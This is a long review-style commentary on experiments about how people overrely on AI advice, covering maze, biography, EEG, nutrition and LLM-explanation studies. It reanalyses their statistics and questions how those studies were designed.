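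The researchers wanted agreement with a wrong answer to reflect the AI's influence, so they looked for biographies on which people would not make the same mistake on their own. They chose 30 that the classifier had got wrong and asked 12 volunteers to judge them without AI. They dropped the 11 for which the volunteers' most common answer matched the AI's, then picked 14 of the remaining 19 to cover a wide range of difficulty.

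The researchers recruited 200 participants through Prolific and required them to have at least an undergraduate degree. Each participant first judged nine of the 14 biographies without AI. They then judged the other five with the AI's wrong answer shown, mixed with 14 others that the AI got right. The AI was therefore right on 14 of the 19 biographies in this second stage, or 73.7%. Participants didn't know this figure and got no feedback.

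The researchers divided the 14 biographies at random for each person, so about 129 people answered each biography without AI and about 71 answered it with AI. They used the unaided answers to calculate the final difficulty scores and to estimate how many people would have chosen the AI's wrong answer without its advice.

Participants received £2.00 plus £0.01 for each correct answer, or about £8 an hour. A check that raised their chance of being right from 74% to 94% would earn them an average of 0.2 pence, about as much as they made in one second. They therefore had almost no financial reason to examine the highlights closely.

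### How the effect changed with difficulty

Zhang and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the 1,000 decisions in which participants saw a wrong AI answer. They report three odds ratios for accepting it:

| | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 581 | 205 to 2,181 | < .001 |
| Explanation | 2.99 | 1.30 to 6.83 | .030 |
| Interaction of the two | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.64 | .039 |

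The ratio of 581 compares a difficulty of 1 with a difficulty of 0, but the biographies ranged only from 0.055 to 0.611. (The paper's text gives a range of 0.1 to 0.66, but the scores in its appendix fit the later analysis.) The odds of accepting the wrong answer rose about 34-fold between the easiest and the hardest biography.

The second ratio looks as if explanations tripled the odds of accepting a wrong answer, but it means the opposite. The appendix codes the group with explanations as −0.5 and the group without them as +0.5, so the odds were three times as high *without* explanations. The ratio also applies only at a difficulty of 0, where everyone agrees, because the interaction makes the effect change with difficulty. In log-odds, the difference between the groups is

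without explanation − with explanation = 1.10 − 2.22 × difficulty

The odds of accepting the wrong answer are the same with and without an explanation at a difficulty of about 0.50 (1.10 / 2.22), where 60% of unaided people choose the same profession. Only three of the 14 biographies are harder than that. On the easiest biography, the odds were 2.7 times as high without an explanation as with one, while on the hardest they were 1.3 times as high with an explanation.

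This calculation assumes that the researchers used the raw difficulty scores. Subtracting the average first would have moved the crossing point. The other results support the assumption, because if the researchers had subtracted the average, the model would imply that people accepted only about 6% of wrong answers on a biography of average difficulty, whereas a separate model of the medium biographies gives a figure between 43% and 48%.

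That model is one of three that Zhang and colleagues fitted after sorting the biographies into easy (below 0.25), medium (0.25 to 0.5) and hard (above 0.5). Converting their coefficients into percentages gives the share of people who chose the AI's wrong answer:

| | Biographies | No AI | AI's answer only | AI's answer with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium | 8 | 26% | 48% | 43% |
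| Hard | 3 | 51% | 74% | 77% |

Zhang and colleagues had expected explanations to make no difference on easy biographies, because people could judge those without help, and to increase overreliance on hard ones. They were surprised that the AI misled people even on the easiest biographies. On those, people were 93% accurate without AI, 78% accurate when they saw the wrong answer without highlights, and 86% accurate when they saw it with highlights, so the highlights recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

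### Coincidence on the hard biographies

Half of the people without AI chose the AI's wrong answer on the hard biographies, and only 34% chose the right one. So the check with 12 volunteers had failed to remove the biographies on which people tended to make the AI's mistake on their own. A large part of the 74% and 77% in the table reflects people who would have chosen the same wrong answer without the AI.

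The acceptance rate from *Beyond AI advice*, described earlier, corrects for this by using the unaided baseline to count only the people whom the advice could have swayed. The AI's answer alone swayed about 18% of them on easy biographies, 29% on medium ones and 46% on hard ones. With highlights, the figures were 9%, 22% and 52%. The AI's influence therefore did grow with difficulty, though less steeply than raw overreliance suggests.

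Some of the hard biographies also supported AI answers that were scored as wrong. One describes a woman who had been a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years. The AI answered "professor", but the dataset listed her as a psychologist. Another describes the founder of a centre that helps children with learning difficulties, whom the AI called a psychologist and the dataset listed as a teacher. Participants who accepted these answers had good evidence for them and could not have worked out the dataset's label by reading more carefully, so their mistakes are a poor measure of how carefully they treated the AI's advice.

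### How strong the evidence is

The claim that explanations help on easy biographies rests mainly on the interaction (p = .039). Zhang and colleagues also tested, at each of the three difficulty levels, whether highlights changed how much the AI's wrong answer raised agreement above the unaided level. The effect of highlights was not significant at any level (p = .141 for easy, .21 for medium and .585 for hard). Both groups share the same baseline, so these tests in effect compare the groups directly. Even the apparent benefit on easy biographies, a fall from 21% to 13%, could therefore be due to chance. Each group made only about a hundred decisions on the three easy biographies, so the difference is about eight or nine decisions.

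Splitting the biographies into three groups discards information, so the tests could easily miss a real effect. The full model uses all 14 difficulty scores and can better detect a trend. But it assumes that the explanation's effect, measured in log-odds, changes linearly with difficulty, so its estimate for the easy biographies also depends on the results for the others.

Accuracy followed a similar pattern. On easy biographies, people with highlights were more accurate when the AI was wrong, and this advantage shrank as difficulty rose, but the interaction was not significant (p = .118). The interval printed for it, 1.21 to 33.1, excludes an odds ratio of 1 and so seems inconsistent with the p-value. The standard error in the appendix implies a wider interval, about 0.7 to 59, which fits the p-value better. For agreement with the AI, the same calculation gives an interval of about 0.01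 to 0.96, which barely excludes 1.

Another problem is that the model treats the participants, but not the biographies, as a sample from a larger population. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) warns that ignoring variation among either participants or stimuli can substantially bias the results. The highlights may have exposed the AI's mistake in one easy biography, for instance because the AI had relied on an irrelevant word, and made no difference in another. If the effect of explanations varies this much between biographies, a few unusual ones at one end of the difficulty scale can create an apparent trend. The model ignores this possibility, so the true p-value for the interaction is probably higher than .039.

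Data Colada, a blog about research methods, notes that earlier papers on this problem recommended using dozens or even hundreds of items, but it places more weight on choosing items that produce an effect for the reason the researchers have in mind. It is also unclear whether the biographies did this, because the easy and hard ones differed in more than difficulty. The text of the easy ones gave little support to the AI's answer. For example, the AI called one woman a professor when her biography said she had taught at an elementary school since 2002. The text of the hard ones often supported the AI's answer, so the highlighted words may have looked like good reasons. The explanation could have become less useful because people were unsure, or because the AI's mistakes were more reasonable.

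Zhang and colleagues analysed only the AI's wrong answers, so they don't report how the highlights affected people when the AI was right. The lower overreliance on easy biographies could therefore have come with more underreliance.

The abstract's suggestion that explanations might increase overreliance in the hardest decisions has the least support. It is based on the small difference between 74% and 77%. Zhang and colleagues say an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, on a similar but very hard text task, is consistent with it. In their own study, it is a guess about biographies harder than any they used.

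An optional survey at the end, which 91 people answered, asked how much they had thought about the AI's answer. Neither difficulty nor explanations made a significant difference. Among people who had correctly rejected a wrong answer, those with highlights said they had considered accepting it slightly more (p = .06). Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that difficulty and explanations affected people without their noticing. But people may misremember what they had considered several minutes earlier, and the half who skipped the survey may have engaged less.

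### Noisy images and brain activity

Disagreement within a group doesn't show how hard a decision was for a particular person. Zhang and a different group of colleagues tried to measure this directly in a laboratory study, *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024). They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and analysed data from 34 people who identified objects in photographs that the researchers had blurred with visual noise.

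Each participant saw 240 images, each with four possible answers. They had six seconds to answer alone, then saw the AI's answer and had another six seconds to decide. The AI was right on 80% of the images. For half of the images, participants also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the image that most influenced the AI.

The researchers estimated mental workload from two kinds of brain wave. When a task becomes more demanding, theta waves at the front of the head tend to grow stronger, and alpha waves further back tend to grow weaker. Dividing the first by the second gives a workload index:

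workload = theta power at the front / alpha power at the back

For each participant, a clustering program used this index to sort the images into low and high workload. The researchers had already labelled the images easy, medium or hard, based on how other people had done on them. For the easy and hard images, the two methods agreed 79% of the time. The researchers expected some disagreement, since a blurred chair that one person recognizes at once may be unrecognizable to another. But some of the disagreement is probably measurement error, because a six-second EEG recording is noisy.

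Overreliance was higher on the high-workload images. The researchers measured it with a version of relative self-reliance, the share of cases in which a person keeps a correct first answer after seeing wrong advice. The odds of keeping the correct answer were about 90% lower when workload was high (odds ratio 0.10, interval 0.03 to 0.21). If the researchers coded low and high workload as −0.5 and +0.5, self-reliance fell from about 97% to 74% for a typical participant.

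Part of that fall comes from how the researchers adapted the measure to four answers. When a person's first answer and the AI's were both wrong but different, switching to the AI's answer counted as overreliance, but staying with the first answer didn't count either way. These cases can only lower the score, and people start with a wrong answer more often on hard images. Suppose someone keeps eight of ten right answers, for a score of 80%. If they again keep eight of ten on harder images but also switch four times from one wrong answer to another, their score drops to 8 out of 14, or 57%. The researchers don't report how much of the fall came from such cases.

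When workload was high, people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one slightly less often, though the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants had become more willing to give up their own answers but worse at choosing when to do it, and had not simply started to trust the AI blindly.

On low-workload images, people with the AI's help were right about 92% of the time, more often than either people or the AI alone (complementary performance). On high-workload images, they were right about 71% of the time and would have done better by copying the AI.

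The heatmaps had no significant effect on self-reliance overall (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.64 to 1.74), and their effect did not differ significantly between low and high workload (interval 0.16 to 1.37). They also had no significant effect on accuracy or on the acceptance of correct advice. The study was too small to rule out moderate effects, especially a difference between workload levels, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the pattern in the biography study.

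The heatmaps were also a poor tool for catching errors. If the AI mistakes a blurred cat for a dog, the heatmap will probably mark the animal, which is the right place to look whichever answer is correct. The researchers thought that heatmaps might still lead people to accept more correct advice, by drawing attention to objects they had overlooked. This didn't happen, perhaps because few images had objects that people overlooked.

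### Checking the AI against one's own answer

In the biography paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that people need an answer of their own to check the AI against. Someone who already thinks a biography describes a schoolteacher can see from the highlights that the names of universities misled the AI. But if they can't decide between a psychologist and a professor, they have no firm view to compare with the few highlighted words that favour "professor". Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, apply the same reasoning to both studies. They write that when people are very uncertain, a recommendation does little to help them understand the decision, and they have little choice but to rely on it.

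This explanation fits a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, which the biography paper cites. They found that feature-based explanations led to more appropriate reliance in a task that participants knew something about, but not in one they knew less about. However, people can know little about a subject and still find a particular case easy, so the study supports the explanation only indirectly.

In the EEG study, every participant had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's, yet many gave up right answers when workload was high. This suggests that overreliance depends on how sure people are of their answer, not just on whether they have one. The researchers asked participants how confident they were after each first answer but did not use the replies in the paper. Comparing confident and unconfident people on the same image would have tested this explanation more directly than comparing easy images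 with hard ones.

The explanation also has to account for why people who could answer by themselves needed highlights. On the easy biographies, 4% chose the AI's wrong answer when they worked alone, but 21% did when they saw the AI's answer. Some probably accepted it without reading carefully, while others doubted their own judgment when it conflicted with the AI's. The highlights could have helped the first group by pointing to a few words worth reading, and the second by showing that the AI's reasons were weak. The reported results can't distinguish between these possibilities because they don't include how long people spent on each biography or whether they looked at the highlighted words.

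Zhang and colleagues think such explanations could help a human supervisor find the software's mistakes in large volumes of easy decisions, such as clear-cut content moderation cases. For harder decisions, they suggest giving people information about the case instead of about the AI's inner workings. One system they mention cites published research to support its medical recommendations, as a doctor might when advising a colleague.

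Zhang and Reicherts describe a study with airline pilots who had to decide where to divert a flight. One version of the system recommended an airport. Another gathered the relevant information in a table, kept it up to date and marked possible problems at each airport. The table led to less overreliance than the recommendation, and pilots took about as long to decide with either version. The table helped pilots form their own view of the options, whereas participants given an ambiguous biography could not form one from a few highlighted words.

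## Delayed and partial explanations

The highlighted path in the maze studies reduced overreliance by making the AI's answer quicker to check. Other researchers have instead made people wait or think before they can accept an answer, or left out part of the explanation. These researchers think people stop judging each suggestion separately and settle on a general rule about when to follow the AI, and they use cognitive forcing to interrupt that habit.

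Hospitals use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis to make doctors reconsider their first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this idea to AI advice.

### The nutrition experiment

Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. Every meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the others. The simulated AI identified it in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognize that ingredient and suggested replacing one with few carbohydrates.

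The explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognized and its four best replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. Two designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these added the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing designs delayed them:

- Answer first: participants decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
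- Wait: a message told participants for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.
- On request: participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Another group worked without AI. No group saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the experiment can show whether forcing improved the use of an explanation but not whether the explanation itself helped.

Each participant used two designs and judged 12 scored meals with each. The suggestion was wrong for three of the 12. Participants were paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and only the best performer in each of three batches got a $3 bonus, so most people earned nothing extra by being careful. The researchers recruited 260 people on Mechanical Turk and kept 199. Most of those excluded (49) had repeatedly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate.

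### Effects on wrong and right suggestions

When the AI was wrong, participants chose the ingredient to replace as follows:

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points (p = .003). But people who used them still found the right ingredient much less often than people without AI. For the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance was 30% with an immediate explanation and 26% with forcing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

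Buçinca and colleagues don't report how often people accepted right suggestions, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Over all meals, people found the right ingredient 56% of the time with an immediate explanation and 57% with forcing. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, accuracy on the meals where the AI was right must have been about 72% and 67%, respectively. On average, participants got 0.57 more answers right with forcing on the three meals with wrong suggestions and about 0.45 fewer on the other nine. The 5-point drop on those nine meals may be chance, but it would explain why total accuracy hardly changed.

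Someone who always accepted the AI's ingredient would have scored 75%, higher than the average with any design. People working alone scored 42%. The AI was much better at this task than the people it advised, whereas in the maze studies the two were about equally accurate. A design that makes people trust their own judgment more can do little to raise their scores when their judgment is so much worse than the AI's.

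The results also fit poorly with the suggestion by Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations failed here because checking them took as much effort as the task. Participants could find the AI's mistake without adding up calories, by comparing a short list of ingredients with the photograph and noticing that, say, the rice was missing. Few of those who saw the explanation without a delay did so. Perhaps they didn't realize that the list was worth comparing, or didn't think it worth a few seconds when a right answer earned them nothing.

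### Designs that people liked less

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people did best on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted least. They base this on correlations showing that the more people trusted the system and wanted to use it, the worse they did when it was wrong. But the average ratings of the two kinds of design were closer than the conclusion suggests. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.72 for forcing designs and 3.91 for immediate explanations, and willingness to use the system averaged 3.62 and 3.78, respectively. Neither difference was significant. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but rated the task as equally difficult.

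The correlations may therefore reflect differences between people as much as between designs. Someone who trusts an AI will follow more of its wrong advice whichever design they use.

If people do dislike forcing, they may avoid products that use it. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only for the small share of decisions where it is likely to help. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that employers who measure output have little reason to slow their staff down, especially if a rival product offers the same advice without the delay. It also warns that people may learn to click through a prompt without thinking, as they do with familiar security warnings. Researchers have mostly tested forcing in single sessions, which are too short to show whether this happens.

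Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't always prevent overreliance, even within one session. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), some participants decided alone and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They overrelied about as much as people who saw an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice. The researchers suspect that an argument aimed at a person's own answer is more persuasive and can cancel the benefit of answering first.

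### Leaving part of the explanation out

In the designs described so far, people eventually got the whole explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) withheld part of it, hoping that people would think about the missing part.

In two experiments run through Prolific, everyone saw a solution suggested by the AI, with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, describes the full explanation as showing the complete solution and the partial one as showing some of it. In Study I, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network of points joined by lines that are each labeled with a length. In Study II, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts.

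People who saw a partial explanation accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw none, but people who saw the full explanation accepted even fewer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the design, which is that people accept wrong advice because they don't think enough about it, and that a gap in the explanation makes them think. If that were right, the partial explanation should have worked better than the full one. It may have helped only because of the information it contained.

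It is also possible that the gap did make people think harder, but that they lost more from the missing information than they gained from the extra thought. Researchers could separate the two by having people fill in the missing step and then showing them the rest. (The line that stopped at a wall in the third maze study also left out part of a route, but there the break marked the error.)

The ranking covers only wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show whether partial explanations also made people reject more correct ones, as the forcing designs in the nutrition experiment may have done. De Jong and colleagues recommend partial explanations for fields such as medical diagnosis, where accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful. But full explanations prevented more overreliance, so partial ones need some other benefit to justify them, such as keeping people in practice. In his 2026 paper,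 de Jong worries that doctors who routinely review an AI's diagnoses may stop developing their own skill, but he leaves open whether designs of this kind would prevent that.

A shortest path is also harder to verify than a maze exit. In a maze, a person only has to check that an unbroken line reaches the exit. If the AI proposes a shortest path of length 14 and shows the whole route, she can add up the numbers to confirm the total, but she still has to search for a shorter route. A full explanation of a shortest path therefore makes checking easier without removing the search, and a partial one leaves her with even more to do.

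Difficulty affected how people used the partial explanations. According to de Jong, participants engaged with them when they felt able to work out the answer themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. In the maze studies, by contrast, the highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only on the hardest mazes. One likely reason is that a highlighted path stays fairly quick to trace as a maze grows, whereas the missing part of a partial explanation gets harder to work out as the task gets harder.

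### Whether the cost-benefit account can be wrong

De Jong considers his results consistent with the maze studies, because in both cases people weighed the effort of using an explanation against its benefit. This account can explain why easier checking and slower acceptance might both reduce overreliance, which would depend on how much more effort checking takes than accepting. A drawn path reduces the effort of checking, while a delay increases the time it takes to accept.

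In the earlier illustration, a 30-second check wasn't worth the participant's time, but a highlighted path made it worthwhile by cutting it to 4 seconds. A 30-second wait could have the same effect, because she can work on the problem while she waits without losing extra time. If she has to answer first, she has already done the work when the advice arrives, so accepting it no longer saves her much.

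This flexibility makes the account harder to refute. If a delay reduces overreliance, a supporter can infer that it made accepting the advice more burdensome, and if it doesn't, they can infer that the delay was too short. No result can count against the account as long as researchers infer how burdensome each option is from the behaviour they want to explain. They have to measure this separately, for instance by timing how long people take to check an answer when told to, or compare designs where it is obvious in advance which is more burdensome.

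The partial explanations come close to such a comparison. The AI's suggestion was on the screen in every condition, so accepting it took no more effort with a partial explanation than with a full one, but checking it did. The cost-benefit account therefore predicts more overreliance with partial explanations, while cognitive forcing predicts less. De Jong and colleagues' results favour the cost-benefit account on this point, which could not easily have explained the opposite result.

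In the nutrition experiment, clicking a button to see advice took about a second, while another design made people wait 30 seconds. On the cost-benefit account, the click should therefore reduce overreliance much less than the wait. If the interruption is what matters, the click might work as well. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among their three forcing designs, but only about 44 people used each, and there were only three wrong suggestions per person, so the experiment could have missed even a large difference. The on-request results are also harder to interpret because people who never clicked couldn't be misled by suggestions they hadn't seen.

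Varying the pay for right answers would be more informative. If forcing works by interrupting a habit, it should reduce overreliance about equally whether a right answer earns one cent or fifty. If people instead weigh effort against reward, the reduction should depend on the pay.

### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is a questionnaire measure of how much a person likes effortful thinking. People with high scores should find checking AI advice less of a burden, but they may not gain more from every explanation. An explanation that takes a lot of effort to follow may help only people who don't mind the effort, while an easy one may mostly help people who would otherwise not have checked at all.

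Buçinca and colleagues gave participants four questions from the measure and divided them at the median score. For wrong suggestions, the results for the choice of ingredient were:

| | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% |
| Low need for cognition: AI's wrong ingredient | 50% | 37% |
| High need for cognition: right ingredient | 8% | 29% |
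| Low need for cognition: right ingredient | 9% | 26% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefited people with a high need for cognition and could widen the gap between the two groups. Overreliance fell significantly only among the high scorers. But a fall of 20 points in one group and 13 in the other is weak evidence of a difference, given standard errors of 5 or 6 points on each figure. Both groups also became significantly better at finding the right ingredient, by similar amounts. The clearest sign of a difference is in the whole decision, where high scorers improved from 2% to 11% right and low scorers only from 3% to about 6%, but the paper reports no test of whether those improvements differed.

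The table also shows that people who like thinking overrelied *more* than the others, though probably not because they were more gullible. With an immediate explanation, low scorers chose a wrong ingredient other than the one the AI suggested 38% of the time, compared with 16% for high scorers, and a person who picks a wrong answer at random will often disagree with the AI.

Later results on need for cognition are inconsistent. De Jong and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. On hard mazes, however, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no interaction between need for cognition and the explanation.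 A highlighted path may be so easy to follow that it doesn't matter whether a person likes mental effort. But each participant saw only three wrong answers on the hard mazes, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined data from two of their earlier experiments, in which 146 people judged loan applications and 96 judged job applicants. Some participants saw a feature-based explanation of the individual case, and others saw rules or a summary of how the model worked in general. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, feature-based explanations reduced overreliance from about 28% to 11% among people with a low need for cognition (those who enjoy thinking less), but overreliance rose from 17% to about 24% among people with a high need for cognition. Cau and Spano suggest that the latter group may have used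 the details to convince themselves that the AI was right.

That explanation is plausible, but the result is fragile. The interaction was barely significant (p = .041) and is based on 133 decisions, about 33 for each combination of explanation and need for cognition. The loan experiment alone should have produced about 290 decisions with wrong, unconfident advice, but a table heading suggests that the analysis kept only people with particularly high or low need for cognition.

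The reported percentages are also hard to reconcile with the published coefficients. For the hiring task, the coefficients imply that overreliance fell from 81% to 62% among low scorers and rose from 67% to 80% among high scorers. These changes are in the same direction as the reported ones, but the levels of overreliance are several times as high. The reported percentages may describe the loan task, where people could have copied wrong advice much less often.

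Both groups received explanations, so the analysis can't show whether high scorers did worse with feature-based explanations than with the AI's answer and confidence alone. Cau and Spano nevertheless propose that designers might withhold or reword such explanations for people with a high need for cognition when the AI is unsure. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter forcing for people with a low need for cognition. Both proposals work only if the software knows a user's score and the score reliably predicts behaviour. In the original analysis of the loan experiment, Cau (2025) found no significant difference between high and low scorers in accuracy or cognitive load.

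## Written explanations from language models

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers or simple software produced the explanations. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write their own. They usually follow an answer with a few sentences supporting it, which read smoothly whether or not the answer is right. These explanations are often hard to check, unlike the written directions in the maze studies, which were tedious to follow but exposed every error.

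### Readable and checkable text

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people in the United States eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants were paid $3.75 each for about 15 minutes. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", an invented language model. The researchers had prepared the replies with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and half of them were wrong. A reply contained either the answer alone or the answer with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. Each participant saw every type of reply once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

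Participants rated how well each reply justified its answer on a seven-point scale. When replies had no sources, adding an explanation raised the average rating to 5.5 whether the answer was right or wrong, up from 2.6 for right answers and 2.8 for wrong ones.

Some of the wrong explanations were easy to check. In one reply, the model claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, so a reader could work out that the share is about half. Other errors can't be detected from the text alone. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT argued for and against a claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. It ranked him third in one argument and fifth, which is correct, in the other, citing Wikipedia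 both times. Someone who doesn't follow baseball would have to look up the ranking, however simple the wording.

An explanation can be readable without describing how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes whether an explanation is readable, whether it describes how the model reached its answer, and whether it helps people make better decisions. Users don't always make these distinctions. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least partly accurate accounts of how it had reached its answers. Someone who believes this may take an orderly explanation as a sign that the answer was worked out carefully.

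### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants accepted Theta's answers at these rates:

| Reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw only the answer, because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right. Much of the 78.2% is therefore probably coincidence. The rows can still be compared because the researchers randomly assigned the types of reply to questions.

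Explanations made people more likely to accept a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. They also made people less curious. When an answer was wrong and had no sources, adding an explanation reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether the style of an explanation matters. They paid 320 people from Prolific a flat $5 each. Half used census details to judge whether a person earned more than a certain income, and the other half judged whether a secondary-school student had passed a course. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o made a prediction for each case. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone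 judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

The researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance on the AI and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = .44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = .03). The increase with persuasive explanations was just short of significant, and extremely persuasive ones had no clear effect, perhaps because people found them overdone.

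In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at the AI's correct and incorrect predictions. The increase in reliance appeared to come largely from the incorrect ones. They show this split in a graph but don't report a significance test for it, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall increase.

The accuracy results point the same way, though. Each case had two possible answers, and the AI was right about 70% of the time, or on 14 of 20 cases. If explanations had raised acceptance of all predictions by 10 percentage points, participants would have gained 1.4 correct decisions on average and lost 0.6, which would have raised accuracy by 4 points. For accuracy to stay level, acceptance of wrong predictions has to rise 2.3 times as much as acceptance of right ones. (The real increase in acceptance may have been smaller than 10 points, and the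 experiment could have missed a gain of a point or two in accuracy.)

In another exploratory analysis, response times differed among the groups (p = .03), mainly because people took much longer to decide after an extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers started timing once the whole explanation had appeared. The words appeared at about 16 a second, much faster than people read, so the measured time probably included some reading. But the explanations in all three styles were similar in length, so reading alone is unlikely to account for the difference. Participants may have stopped to think about the exaggerated language, but the extra time didn't make them more accurate.

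The model in this experiment is no longer new. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with more recent models and found them similar enough to the original ones that they don't expect very different results, but they haven't tested the newer ones on people.

### The 2023 fact-checking experiment

Researchers first saw this pattern in earlier language models. Si and colleagues asked 80 people from Prolific to judge whether claims were true or false, and paid them at least $14 an hour. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles with the aim of fooling readers. Each participant judged 20 claims in one of five conditions, with 16 people in each. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which was right about 78% of the claims. The table gives the participants' own accuracy:

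| What participants saw | ChatGPT's explanation right | ChatGPT's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Participants judged 35% of the claims correctly when the explanation was wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, this means an overreliance of 65%. They spent about as long on these claims as on those with right explanations, which suggests that they didn't notice anything wrong. Participants most often commented that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted a passage, and that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

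No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the experiment shows that wrong advice with an explanation misleads people, but not how much the explanation adds to the harm. Kim and colleagues did include that comparison and found that explanations had a much smaller effect on how often people accepted wrong answers, about 5 points without sources and 9 points with them.

### An exception on law-school questions

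Fluent explanations don't always make people worse at catching errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw explanations written by a language model got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the prediction and 55.5% for those who saw expert explanations. They agreed with 89.2% of the right predictions and found the right answer 47.5% of the time when the prediction was wrong, both the highest rates for any form of help in the experiment.

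Participants also rated these explanations the clearest and trusted them most, so here the clearest explanations were also the most useful. One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the argument against the text. That isn't possible with a claim about a baseball manager's record. This can't be the whole reason, because Bansal and colleagues' study also used LSAT questions, and short arguments written by people did not improve accuracy on them. Longer explanations that work through the problem may be easier to check than two-sentence ones, but even with them, people got more than half of the questions wrong when the AI was wrong.

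### Reasoning steps and summaries

Some language models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Companies often show users a summary instead of the full trace. The steps in a trace don't always match how the model arrived at its answer, even though they seem to give a complete route that a person can follow, as the path through a maze did. A trace can also contain errors when the answer is right.

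Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested traces on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow the subject matter but would mostly be unable to solve the problems. Participants judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were right, and four of them were. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. The answers and traces came from DeepSeek R1, and other language models wrote the summaries and the remaining explanations. There were about 25 people in each group:

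| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

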